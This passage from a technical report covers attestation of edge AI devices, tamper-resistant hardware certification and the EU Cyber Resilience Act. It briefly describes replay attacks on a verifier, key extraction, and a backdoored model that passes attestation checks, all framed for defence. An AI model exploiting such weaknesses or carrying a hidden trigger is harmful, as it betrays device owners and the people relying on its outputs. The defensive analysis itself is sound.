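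4. The key service forwards this evidence to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, compares the measurements with its reference values, and returns a signed result.
6. The key service applies its own rules, such as refusing cameras that their owners have reported stolen. If the camera passes, the service encrypts the model key with the temporary locking key and sends it.
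7. The protected area unlocks the model key, decrypts the model and starts the detector.

The temporary keys stop an attacker who relays messages between a healthy camera and the service from keeping the model key, because only the protected area that signed the evidence can unlock the reply. Sokolov (2026) notes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that signing extra data along with the evidence is an established technique, and Intel's SGX reserves a field for it.

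Birkholz and colleagues compare this arrangement to an employer's background check, because the relying party sends the evidence to the verifier. In their "passport" model, the camera itself sends the evidence to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to several services. This model suits a camera that needs a model key, access to a network and a login for a video archive.

Both arrangements make the camera depend on a network connection. If the power returns before the network does, the camera cannot get its model key or run its detector. The maker could store the key permanently in the protected area, but then anyone who stole the camera would have unlimited time to try to extract the key.

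### Why the random number must be new

Without a nonce, an attacker could record a report from a healthy camera, change the camera's software and send the old report again. The signature would still be genuine and the measurements would still match. A new nonce forces the camera to sign a new report.

The nonce must also be too long to guess. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025), which defines the standard format for attestation messages, requires at least 64 random bits. If an attacker got a healthy camera to sign a million different nonces in advance, the chance that the verifier's next nonce was among them would be about 1 in 18 trillion. With 16-bit nonces, the attacker would need only 65,536 recorded reports to cover every possibility.

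Attestation results also need protection against replay. A camera that carries its result as a "passport" could show last month's after someone has replaced its software, so the relying party needs its own nonce or a strict expiry time. Signed timestamps are another option, but many TEEs have no trusted clock. A server can instead send the same regularly changing label to all devices and verifiers, which takes fewer messages, but an attacker who delays the labels can make old evidence look current.

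A verifier can also receive a nonce and fail to check it. In *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, Sokolov (2026) tested Veraison, an open-source verifier, by sending it a valid report and then sending the same report in a new session with a different nonce. Veraison accepted both. Its second result contained the new nonce, which made it look as though Veraison had checked the report against it.

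Veraison leaves this check to a separate module for each type of device. Sokolov examined the code of five modules. The three for Arm and AMD platforms compared the nonces, but the two for trusted platform modules did not. After Sokolov added the comparison to one of those two, Veraison rejected the repeated report. The test simulated the security chip in software, but the fault was in the verifier, so a real chip would not have prevented it.

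A Veraison contributor proposed a correction in July 2026, and a maintainer approved it. The correction makes the device's nonce available for comparison and adds tests for repeated reports, but it does not include Sokolov's rule for rejecting a mismatch. Operators should therefore send an old report to their own verifier to check whether it is rejected.

### Measuring software as it starts

A measurement here is usually a cryptographic hash of a piece of software. Each start-up stage measures the next one before running it. Measured boot records what ran so that someone else can judge it, whereas secure boot blocks unapproved software from running.

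A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip, or an equivalent built into another chip, that can keep this record. It has registers that software cannot simply overwrite. Software can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

A much simpler rule shows the idea. Suppose the TPM multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement and keeps the last two digits. The bootloader, which starts the operating system, measures 7, the system's kernel measures 4 and the model measures 9. Starting from 0, the register becomes:

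0 × 3 + 7 = 7

7 × 3 + 4 = 25

25 × 3 + 9 = 84

If someone alters the kernel so that it measures 5, the final value is 87. The bootloader recorded the 5 before the kernel started, so the kernel cannot remove it. Under this simple rule, the altered kernel could still produce the expected 84 by reporting 6 for the model, because 26 × 3 + 6 = 84. A cryptographic hash makes it practically impossible to find a false measurement that gives the expected final value.

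To produce evidence, the TPM signs a summary of the registers together with the nonce. It relies on other code to measure the software, so the record is only as reliable as the device's root of trust. Oesch and colleagues warn that a hash reported by an untrusted application proves little.

The record covers the model only if some stage measures it. In Sokolov's experiment on AI agents, one register held a placeholder number for the model's measurement, and a simple verifier detected when that number changed. The experiment used a software TPM and no actual model file. Sokolov also notes that measuring the model takes engineering work that not all deployments have done.

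In October 2026, the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that specifies TPMs, described a product closer to practical use. In a demonstration with its member SecEdge, a device stores an AI application encrypted and locked to that device. A program in the protected area verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into working memory. The account is promotional and contains no report of attempts to break the system.

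Very small devices often have no TPM. For these, Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) specifies a scheme known as DICE. Each chip holds a unique device secret, and its hardware combines this secret with a measurement of the first code that runs:

first derived secret = hash(device secret, measurement of the first code)

That code derives the next secret from its own secret and a measurement of the next piece of software, and so on. Embedded Computing Design's *DICE offers enhanced security and unique device identification* explains that each layer must erase its own secret before handing over control. A compromised application then cannot calculate the secrets belonging to different software.

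If someone changes the first code that runs on a DICE device, every later secret changes too, and the device can no longer sign with its previous keys. A legitimate update has the same effect, so the maker has to prepare the verifier for the new keys. DICE needs little hardware, but that hardware must protect the original device secret well. An attacker who reads this secret out of the chip can calculate all the later secrets for the approved software, because the measurements of that software need not be secret.

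### One verifier for several makers

The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) gives devices from different makers a common way to express their claims, which could spare an owner with cameras from four makers from running four verifiers. These claims can include a device's serial number, manufacturer, software version, time since the last restart and location. Another claim reports debug access at one of five levels, from "enabled" to "disabled fully and permanently". A camera that shipped with a debug interface switched on, as Flock's did, would have to report "enabled" if it used this claim correctly.

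Two cameras can send valid tokens in the common format that have almost no claims in common, because every claim is optional unless a particular use requires it. Receivers normally ignore claims they do not recognize. To make tokens more consistent, a group of makers and buyers can agree on a profile that fixes the required claims, the type of signature and the way to ensure freshness. Lundblade and colleagues include a profile for small devices, but the only claim it requires is the nonce.

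Measurements are the hardest part to standardize. Lundblade and colleagues write that no standard can define what to measure across all hardware and operating systems, so the verifier still needs information from each maker. A standard can, however, define a simple set of outcomes for each comparison: success, failure, not run or absent. An owner can use these outcomes to write one rule for all four makers' cameras, though "success" may cover the whole operating system on one camera and only the bootloader on another.

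Adoption has gone furthest in specifications and open-source software. The IETF published EAT as a proposed standard in April 2025. Two months later, *Arm's Platform Security Architecture (PSA) Attestation Token* (Tschofenig, Frost and colleagues, 2025) defined a profile of EAT for Arm-based devices. It was published as an independent submission, not an IETF standard. The document's page lists four open-source implementations. Two produce tokens on devices, while Veraison and the Python tool iat-verifier can both produce and check them. These implementations make the format usable, but they are weak evidence of how many cameras on sale produce such tokens.

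Other platforms still have their own formats for evidence. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Trustee that treats Intel's and AMD's protected machines as four platforms, because Microsoft's Azure cloud wraps the evidence differently from a plain server. Each format needs its own code in the verifier. A flaw in the code for one obscure device could let an attacker take over the verifier and approve every other device.

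Sadri Sinaki and colleagues propose that the device supply or identify the checking program along with its evidence. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox and includes its hash in the result, so the relying party can see which program checked the evidence. Their prototype handled AMD's and Intel's evidence and issued standard tokens. This approach avoids a software update on every verifier for each new device, but someone still has to decide which checking programs to trust. The common format for results was still a draft in mid-2026.

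### Microsoft's conditions for release

Microsoft's September 2026 guidance for edge AI in customer-owned environments extends this exchange from model keys to data and credentials. Under it, an organization should have attestation of the runtime and provenance records for the components the runtime will load before releasing any of them. These components include the model's weights, descriptions of the tools it can use, instructions for agents and indexes of the documents it searches, any of which can change how the system behaves.

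A signature on a component shows who issued it, but not whether the computer that built it was in a trustworthy state. Microsoft therefore treats the build computer as another runtime whose state needs evidence, and continues the chain until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts. Changes made on site should show up as departures from the approved state, not be accepted unnoticed as the new baseline.

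The customer, which has to protect the systems, data and models on site, uses attestation evidence to keep the model's behaviour within bounds. The publisher uses it to protect the model, and the integrator, which assembles the system, uses it to check the supply chain.

Microsoft leaves some decisions open and tells organizations to list their sensitive assets, the software that can reach them and the party responsible for releasing each asset. In a hospital, for example, the publisher might decide whether a scanner gets the weights, while the hospital decides whether it gets patient records, so the scanner could pass one party's check and fail the other's.

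Microsoft also recommends treating each release as a lease that the device has to renew with new evidence. With a one-hour lease, a camera compromised just after a renewal keeps its access for almost an hour. A camera that is often offline for three days needs a lease of more than three days, or it will stop working during an outage. A lease works well for a login, which the server can refuse once it expires, but less well for model weights, which an attacker can copy while the lease is still valid.

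Even a device in perfect condition can run a model that someone has manipulated through its inputs. Microsoft's guidance describes a separate program with fixed rules that sits between the model and anything it can act on. If a factory model recommended opening a valve, this program would check whether the action is on the approved list, limit how often it can happen and release the necessary credential. Irreversible actions need independent approval or a physical safeguard. The guidance doesn't report tests of these patterns, so a buyer should ask for evidence that a particular product implements them.

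### Where attestation falls short

**An attached accelerator may be missing from the attestation report.** Oesch and colleagues note that measuring the main processor gives no information about the accelerator beside it, which may be running altered internal software. The RATS architecture covers composite devices, in which each part produces its own evidence and one part collects it all for the verifier.

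In EAT, the main token can contain the accelerator's signed token. If the two were sent separately, an attacker could combine the main processor's report with one from a healthy accelerator in another camera. Each part also has to report its own debug status, because debugging can be locked on the main processor but open on the accelerator. This requires an accelerator that can measure its software and sign a report. If it cannot, the designer can keep secret weights away from it, as TEESlice does, and check its multiplications with Slalom's method.

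**A device's software can change after a correct measurement.** A nonce proves that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may date from a start-up weeks earlier. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) describes Keylime, an open-source system that uses a TPM to check a distant machine while it runs as well as at start-up. This catches more changes than a start-up check alone, but malicious code can still enter the memory of an approved program without changing the measured file. More frequent checks give an attacker less time before the next check but use more energy and network traffic.

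A device can also tie its answers to its measured state. Sokolov's experiment placed a hash of an agent's outcome in the signed report, and the verifier rejected a different outcome presented with the same report. A camera processing 30 images a second could do this once a minute, with a single hash covering 1,800 answers. The hash would make it possible to detect an answer swapped later, but the report would not prove that the approved model had computed the original answer. An auditor could try to repeat the calculation from the saved images, but rounding differences between machines could make the results differ.

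**An approved model may contain a backdoor.** If someone inserts a hidden trigger during training and the maker signs the finished model without noticing, every camera will correctly report that it has the approved file. The model will also pass a check of its origin records, because it came through the official process. Microsoft's checks on the build system make it harder to insert a backdoor unnoticed during the build, but they do not detect one introduced through the training data. Oesch and colleagues conclude that the main remaining defence is to test the model's behaviour, for instance with inputs whose correct answers the owner knows.

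**Stolen attestation keys allow false reports.** A thief with the key can sign any measurement with any new nonce, as Chuang and colleagues did after extracting keys from server processors. The token's other claims, including the camera's location, can't be trusted either. Birkholz and colleagues recommend specialized hardware where physical attack is a serious risk, and note that a simple Bluetooth speaker may have no isolation beyond its sturdy housing. EAT sets no minimum level of protection, so either kind of device can produce a correctly signed token.

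Generating the key inside the device avoids leaving a copy of it in the factory. An owner with 500 cameras can also give the verifier a list of those 500 keys, instead of accepting every camera the manufacturer has endorsed. The verifier will then reject a key stolen from another customer's camera, but it will still accept one stolen from the owner's cameras until the owner notices the theft and removes that key from the list.

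### Shutting out the owner's software

The protection that stops a thief from installing software on a camera can also stop its owner from doing so. One EAT claim, "oemboot", reports whether the device started with software that the manufacturer authorized. A value of "true" means that the manufacturer fully controls the firmware and operating system, and neither the user nor a company that owns the device may replace them. A service could refuse any device that does not report "true".

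This could put an owner at a disadvantage for improving security. If a maker abandoned a camera with an operating system as old as the Android 8.1 in Flock's first-generation cameras, the owner might install a maintained replacement. The old system would match the maker's reference values and the safer one would not, because a verifier checks whether software is on an approved list, not whether it is good.

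The architecture allows someone other than the manufacturer to write that list. Birkholz and colleagues describe owners who run their own endorser, and the owner of a verifier can set its rules. A city could approve its own operating system and use attestation to make sure its cameras run nothing else. This works as long as the city controls the services the cameras need. If only the manufacturer's server can supply the model key, the cameras must run software on the manufacturer's list to get it.

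The maker may have a fair reason to refuse, since software the owner controls might copy the model. That justifies withholding the maker's model, but not disabling the camera. A fairer design would keep the maker's model locked but let the camera start with the owner's software and run a model the owner chooses. Buyers have the most influence over this before they sign the contract, when they can ask for the right to set reference values and for a way to keep using the hardware after the maker shuts down its verifier.

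## Certified tamper resistance and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A camera maker that wants evidence that a stolen camera will resist tampering can buy a security chip that an independent laboratory has already tested by attacking it. One widely used grading scheme is FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. These modules are the hardware and software that store keys and encrypt data. According to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*, the standard took effect in September 2019 and aligns US testing with the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Both standards have four security levels.

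### From ordinary parts to a full envelope

NIST (2009), the US standards institute, described the four levels in a draft of FIPS 140-3. The final version moved some requirements between levels, as AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024) explains. For physical security, the levels are now roughly as follows:

| Level | Construction | What a tester tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial parts with a standard protective coating | Inspecting the parts and documents |
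| 2 | An opaque cover with a coating, seals or locks that show signs of entry | Getting in without leaving a trace, or seeing inside through a vent |
| 3 | A strong case that erases the keys when someone opens a cover or door | Opening the cover, probing through vents, and running the module outside its normal voltage and temperature |
| 4 | A sensing envelope on every side, plus built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberate faults | Breaking in from any direction, and causing faults |

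At level 3, testers check that the module stays secure outside its normal voltage and temperature range, but only level 4 requires protection against deliberately induced faults. A level 3 chip can therefore be vulnerable to a brief voltage fault that makes it skip a signature check.

The standard also grades 11 areas separately, including physical security, authentication and self-tests, so a buyer needs the grade for physical security as well as the overall one. A software-only module is exempt from the physical requirements because the computer it runs on has to provide that protection. A camera maker could therefore truthfully advertise FIPS-certified encryption even if nobody has tested whether a thief can open the camera.

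Physical security tests still need people with tools. The companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), devotes about 20 pages to physical security, including tests of abnormal conditions. NIST is trying to automate parts of certification, but its *Test Evidence Workstream* excludes physical tests, such as trying to peel off a security sticker without leaving a mark. In September 2025 the programme added guidance on reusing evidence from physical tests, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2025), so a buyer should ask which version of the hardware the laboratory physically tested.

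Certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to a historical list on 21 September 2026, and federal agencies should not include modules with these certificates in new purchases. The move reflects the age of the standard and does not mean that anyone has found a flaw in a particular module.

### Seals, meshes and erased keys

A seal only helps if someone checks it. On a camera several metres above a road, a broken seal may go unnoticed for months, and a seal won't deter a thief who takes the whole camera. Seals are more useful against someone who opens a device, changes it and puts it back. Level 3 requires any seals to have unique numbers or other identifying marks so that an intruder cannot replace one with an identical seal, but the owner has to keep a record of the numbers.

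Tamper detection works while the intrusion is happening. The simplest sensor is a switch that opens when someone lifts the cover, but a thief can avoid it by drilling through the side. To detect drilling, the maker wraps the module in a mesh, a sheet of fine conductive tracks often set in hard resin. A circuit passes a small current through the tracks, and a drill that cuts one or presses two together changes the current and triggers the alarm.

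A module usually responds to tampering by erasing its keys. If a device's model is encrypted, erasing a 16-byte key makes all the stored weights unreadable and is much faster than erasing 12 megabytes of weights. The erasure has to finish before the attacker can reach the memory. The tamper-response circuit has to keep working for as long as the module holds keys, so it normally needs a battery, since a thief can cut the power before opening the case.

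Temperature sensors matter because chilled memory keeps its contents longer after the power goes off, so an attacker might freeze a chip to preserve the key. IBM's 4758, an encryption card for servers, was the first product to reach level 4 under the original version of the standard. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets when it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage, or extreme heat or cold. A later version had level 3 physical security and relied mainly on a contact at the cover instead of a mesh. Level 4 is still used for such cards, and IBM (2023) described the 4770 as meeting FIPS 140-2 at level 4 in all applicable areas.

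Putting a whole AI camera in such an envelope would be difficult, because resin and mesh trap heat and a hot accelerator slows down. Protecting only a small chip that holds the keys is more practical, but the decrypted model then leaves the protected area when the camera uses it.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

Key erasure gives an attacker a new way to disable a device. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker who can trigger the alarm might shut down a satellite or a heart monitor at a critical moment.

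This adds little to the danger for a roadside camera, because a vandal who can reach the mesh with a drill can also smash the lens. It matters more if people depend on the device, or if triggering the alarm is easier than breaking the device, for instance if someone on the pavement can disrupt a sensor with radio interference.

False alarms are a problem even without an attacker. Suppose each camera has one false alarm every 50 years on average, perhaps during a cold night or after a battery failure. A fleet of 10,000 would have:

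10,000 ÷ 50 = 200 false alarms a year, or about four a week

A less sensitive sensor would reduce that number but might miss a careful attacker. Requiring two sensors to agree has the same drawback, because the attacker then needs to defeat only one.

A better approach is to limit what the device loses. A heart monitor could erase the key to a proprietary model and fall back on a simple rule that raises an alarm when the pulse is too fast or too slow. A camera could erase its model key and then request a new one from the maker's server through remote attestation. This works only if the attestation key survives, and a stolen camera might pass the same check. After a tamper alarm, it would be safer to have a technician inspect the camera before the server releases a new key.

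### Scoring an attack

FIPS levels describe how a module must be built and tested. Under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international evaluation scheme, evaluators also rate how much effort an attack takes. They give points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the product and access to it that the attack requires. A higher total means a harder attack.

The table shows scores for two attacks on an imaginary camera. The points for each answer come from the scheme's general evaluation manual, but the answers are invented.

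| Factor | Copying unencrypted storage | Measuring emissions to recover the model key |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to two months: 7 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialized: 4 |
| Total | 5 | 18 |

The weakest attacker the scheme considers can carry out an attack that totals less than 10, so a camera with readable storage would fail at every level. A total of 18 falls in the band from 14 to 19, which requires an attacker of "moderate" potential. A product can pass the most demanding analysis only if every practical attack scores at least 25. The easiest attack decides the result, so resisting the emissions attack doesn't help the camera in this example until its maker encrypts the storage.

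Scores can fall after certification even if the hardware stays the same. If researchers publish software that automates the emissions attack on the camera, a proficient person might need only two weeks. The time would then count 2 points instead of 7 and the expertise 3 instead of 6, and the total would drop from 18 to 10. A buyer should therefore check the date of a certificate and whether the laboratory has repeated its analysis since.

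Smartcards and similar chips have their own table, which scores the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. This matters for a fleet because the first extraction may take months, while later ones may take an afternoon. Neither table accounts for what the attacker gains. A key that unlocks 10,000 cameras scores the same as a key that unlocks one if both take the same effort to extract, so the maker has to consider the size of the fleet separately.

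### Schemes for connected devices

A full Common Criteria evaluation is slow and expensive for a cheap connected device, and several schemes offer something lighter.

PSA Certified, which Arm and a group of testing laboratories launched in 2019, evaluates the root of trust in a chip. At level 1, the maker answers a questionnaire and a laboratory reviews the answers. At level 2, the laboratory attacks the chip with software. At level 3, it adds physical attacks, including side channels and fault injection. Level 2 is therefore mainly evidence about resistance to attacker profile A2 (software control), and level 3 extends that evidence to A3 (possession of a device). If a data sheet lists "PSA Certified" without a level, a buyer can infer very little about how well the chip would resist attack if the device were stolen.

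SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, adapts Common Criteria for the chips and basic software inside connected devices. It has five levels, from self-assessment to an analysis close to that for smartcards. The platform's maker chooses which security functions to claim from a catalogue. Resistance to physical attack is optional, so a platform can have a respectable SESIP level without claiming it. SESIP's main advantage is that a device maker can reuse a chip's certificate instead of paying for the same tests again.

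IEC 62443-4-2 covers finished industrial components, such as controllers. At the second of its four security levels and above, an embedded device needs ways to resist and detect tampering. At the third and above, it must also automatically notify chosen recipients of an attempt. This suits a factory, where someone can respond to the message, but the standard does not measure how much effort it takes to defeat the protection. A controller in a sturdy case with a cover switch and a network alarm might meet the requirement even if its processor would fail a laboratory fault-injection test.

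A high PSA Certified or SESIP level with an explicit physical claim is better evidence than IEC 62443-4-2 conformity that a device can resist a thief with time and a workbench. The tamper alarm specified in IEC 62443-4-2 may be more useful against an intruder who has ten minutes in a factory.

### What the certificate covers

Every cryptographic module has an explicitly defined boundary, and a certificate applies to the parts inside it. The boundary can enclose a whole server card, a single chip or one block within a larger chip.

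Suppose a camera has a certified level 3 security chip that holds the model's decryption key, next to an ordinary processor and an accelerator that nobody has evaluated. At start-up, the security chip checks the processor's software and releases the key. The processor decrypts the model and writes the weights to ordinary memory, where the accelerator reads them. The certificate is good evidence that a thief cannot extract the key from the security chip. It does not cover the key after its release, the weights in memory, the accelerator's emissions or the sensor cable, where someone could replace the picture before the model receives it.

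The maker can narrow this gap by decrypting the model inside the processor's protected area, so the full key never reaches the ordinary operating system. The protected area then needs its own evaluation, and so does the memory if the weights leave the chip.

Device makers have to add some tamper protection themselves, even when they buy a well-equipped chip. AMD sells a tamper monitor for its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, the family on which Memon and colleagues ran their accelerator in a proton beam. The monitor tracks activity on the debug port, can erase a stored key and accepts signals from extra sensors. The device maker has to build it into the design and supply the coatings and the enclosure.

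ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025) states that conformity does not ensure that a module is secure or that its protection is sufficient for the owner of the information. This edition adds an existing standard, ISO/IEC 17825, to its approved tests for side-channel protection, which gives laboratories a common way to measure leakage. ISO/IEC's *Testing cryptographic modules in their field* (2025) provides checklists for testing modules after an organization has installed them, but it too concentrates on the module itself.

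A buyer can ask the supplier to mark the certified boundary on a diagram of the camera, then trace the path of the model, its key and the pictures on that diagram. If any of them crosses the boundary in readable form, the buyer needs evidence beyond the certificate that it is protected.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Certification has mostly been voluntary for device makers, except those that sell to governments or to industries such as payments. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) makes basic security a legal condition for selling nearly any connected hardware or software product in the EU. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

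The Act covers phones, factory controllers and roadside cameras, but excludes medical devices, type-approved cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. It also covers remote processing that the product needs for one of its functions, if the maker designed the software or had it designed. The servers that read number plates for a camera like Flock's would probably be covered, because without them the camera could find a plate but not read it.

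The two parts of the essential requirements cover the properties of the product and the way its maker handles vulnerabilities, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII* explains. Products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. They must protect stored data, limit the ways an attacker can get in and keep only the data they need. Makers must fix vulnerabilities, distribute security updates and have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports from outsiders.

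Several weaknesses in the Flock camera would be hard to defend under these rules. An enabled debug interface gives attackers an unnecessary way in, and encrypting footage does not protect it when a readable key is stored beside it. The Act requires the maker to assess the risks from the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operational environment, then choose suitable protection, but it does not explicitly require a tamper sensor or a mesh. A maker that expects a camera to hang above a public road would have to explain in its technical documents whether theft is a serious risk and why, and Flock's argument about physical access would be a weak justification.

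The maker must support the product for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. If buyers can reasonably expect a factory device to last ten years, five years of support may be too short. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. A camera maker could not easily meet these duties with an operating system that its supplier abandoned years ago, unless the camera maker was prepared to fix the system itself.

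### Who checks the product

The amount of outside checking depends on the category of the product:

| Category | Examples | Route to conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary products | Most factory controllers | The maker assesses the product itself |
| Important, Class I | Home security cameras, operating systems, processors with security functions | The maker assesses it only if it fully applies recognized standards, or has a suitable EU certificate; otherwise an independent body does |
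| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, firewalls | An independent body assesses it, or the maker obtains a suitable EU certificate |
| Critical | Hardware devices with security boxes, smartcards and secure elements | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; until then, the Class II routes |

A hardware device with a security box, such as a card-payment terminal, has a protective casing around its secrets. The EU already has a certification scheme that uses Common Criteria, which scores attacks by the time, expertise and equipment they need, so this scoring can become part of a legal requirement.

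The Act's categories appear to treat a home security camera more strictly than a traffic camera. The home camera is in Class I because the list includes smart home products with security functions. A camera above a road that photographs 3,300 vehicles a day is not a smart home product, so it appears to fall into the ordinary category, where its maker can assess it alone. Adding a tamper-resistant chip does not move a camera into Class II. The Act applies the stricter Class II procedure to the chip when its maker sells it, and the camera maker has to take reasonable care in choosing and integrating the chip.

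One route to independent assessment is for an approved organization, called a notified body, to examine the design documents and samples of critical parts. It tests whether the chosen solutions meet the requirements, and later audits how the maker handles vulnerabilities. The maker remains responsible for making every unit match the approved design. The notified body writes a report, but EU rules let it release the contents only with the maker's agreement, although authorities can request the certificate and technical documents. A city that wants to see the report on cameras it buys would have to make access a condition of the contract.

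The Act expressly allows buyers to set requirements stricter than the law's for their own purchases. A city can therefore demand a level 3 security chip or a laboratory test of the complete camera, even though the maker could legally sell the camera without either.

### Reporting since September 2026

The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. According to EU Monitor's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), the rules for the bodies that assess products apply from 11 June 2026, the reporting duties from 11 September 2026, and makers' remaining obligations from 11 December 2027.

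A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must now send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maker must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines are similar for severe security incidents. The reporting duties also cover products sold before December 2027, so they apply to cameras already installed on streets.

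Reporters published the contents of the stolen Flock camera on 16 September, five days after these duties began. If such a camera had been on the EU market, its maker would probably have had to report the readable key, because outsiders had used it without the owner's permission. The maker might have disputed when the 24 hours started. Flock first responded that it lacked the detail to assess the claims, and a maker in that position could argue that it did not yet know of an exploited vulnerability. Authorities will have to decide how long a company may investigate before they reject that argument.

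The EU's law database marks the Act as changed, but the consolidated text still has the original publication date, 20 November 2024. This suggests that the wording was corrected, not that new duties were added.

### Standards still in preparation

A maker can comply with the Act without using any particular standard. But if it applies a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. For Class I products, applying such a standard also affects whether the maker can avoid an outside assessment.

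The European Commission asked the European standards bodies for 41 standards. iTeh Standards, a distributor, lists a draft of general principles for assessing and treating risks throughout a product's life. The draft leaves product-specific details to other standards. One of these covers smartcard and secure element platforms, and describes such a platform as a tamper-resistant processor with an optional application. This kind of standard will help makers of security chips much more than makers of cameras, whose hardest problem is often how to use the chip.

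If the standard for home security cameras is not ready in time, a camera maker will have to pay for an independent assessment even if its product would have met the standard. If many makers are in the same position, they will be competing for the same assessors in 2027.

Researchers on edge AI may look for guidance in the wrong place. Mavroyiannos and colleagues began their review for the GuardAI project with 886 standards, 734 published and 152 in draft. They screened the titles for robustness, trustworthiness, the cybersecurity of AI systems and the reliability of safety-critical systems. They then read the scopes and kept 28 published standards and four drafts.

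None of the 28 mentions physical tampering in its title or listed scope. Seven deal with bias or data quality, and others cover risk management, testing, encryption, attacks on machine learning and the robustness of neural networks (ISO/IEC 24029). One listed report on the security of training data excludes theft as a traditional cybersecurity problem. The closest of the drafts is an ETSI project on keeping AI products safe and secure after deployment, but its scope does not mention tampering either.

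The review covered five committees: the international committees for AI and for information security, the European committee for AI, and two ETSI committees, for securing AI and for testing methods. The information-security committee, SC 27, prepared ISO/IEC 19790. The review was meant to list every standard from each committee, so this tamper standard should have been among the original 886 and then dropped during screening. The search did not include other relevant committees, namely the IEC committee behind IEC 62443, ETSI's general cybersecurity committee, and the joint European committee on cybersecurity that is preparing standards for the Cyber Resilience Act.

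This selection suits GuardAI, which focuses mainly on robust models. It would be a poor checklist for a device that someone can steal, because an edge AI maker could follow all 28 standards and still leave the model key in readable storage.

### The link to the AI Act

Some edge AI products are also high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, for example if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated machines. Article 15 of the AI Act requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act links the two laws to avoid two separate cybersecurity assessments.

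A product counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and its maker's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the maker's declaration shows that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. That level includes protection, where appropriate, against AI-specific attacks such as manipulated training data and misleading inputs, so disk encryption and timely updates would not be enough by themselves.

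The link does not extend to accuracy and robustness, which the maker has to demonstrate separately.

The AI Act's own assessment procedure normally applies to these products. But if that procedure would let a maker assess its own product, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires a stricter one for that category, the stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements. This exception is meant to stop makers from using the AI Act to avoid an independent check.

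### A voluntary label in the United States

The United States has no equivalent general law. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission adopted the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices that meet security criteria. A code on the label links to details such as how long the maker will provide updates. A presidential order of June 2025 directed federal agencies to prepare to require the label on the consumer devices they buy from January 2027. UL Solutions, the testing company that was to lead the programme's administration, withdrew in December 2025.

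A label lets a careful maker stand out without forcing cheap or experimental products off the market, but a maker with poor security can choose not to apply. The American label covers only consumer products, so it would not help a city choose a licence-plate camera. The EU's CE mark appears on every product that complies, so it cannot show a buyer which camera is better protected against theft.

### Objections on cost

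In its 2022 proposal, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion, or about 2% of the market's turnover of about €1,485 billion. It expected the law to save companies between €180 billion and €290 billion a year in damage from security incidents. The benefit is much less certain than the cost because it depends on how many attacks better products would prevent.

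An average also hides the burden on small makers. If an independent assessment costs €100,000, it adds €1 to the price of each camera for a company that sells 100,000 of them, and €100 for a company that sells 1,000. The main reply is that most products are in the ordinary category and need no outside assessment. A small maker can also buy a certified chip and share the cost of its evaluation with the chip's other customers, but the maker still has to design the rest of the camera, write the documents and provide years of updates.

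In November 2023 the heads of Siemens, Ericsson and Schneider Electric were among those who also warned that a shortage of independent experts to assess products could disrupt supply chains. The long transition was meant to give assessment bodies time to prepare, but much of it will have passed before manufacturers can use the finished standards. The possible shortage is a stronger objection than the general complaint about cost, because a company with a secure product and enough money could still have to wait for an assessment.

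Open-source developers feared that the law would treat volunteers like manufacturers. Much edge AI depends on their work, including runtimes and operating systems, and volunteers might stop publishing free libraries if doing so brought legal duties. The final text addresses much of this concern. It does not apply to people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and it does not count publishing free software as a commercial activity if the developer makes no money from it. Donations can count if they exceed the project's costs and the developer intends to make a profit.

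The Act places lighter duties on "stewards", organizations that give sustained support to open-source software for commercial use. The Linux Foundation, which hosts ONNX, is probably one. Stewards may not put the CE mark on the software, so a camera maker that builds an open-source runtime into its product cannot rely on one and must do its own checks. If the maker finds a vulnerability in the runtime, it must report it to the maintainers and share any fix it has written.

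That could bring maintainers useful fixes from companies that previously used their code without contributing. It could also bring hundreds of security questionnaires from companies trying to document their suppliers. The Act does not require unpaid developers to answer, and a manufacturer that depends on the answers would do better to pay for the maintenance.

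## Recommended practice for whole fleets: the Canadian guidance of 2026

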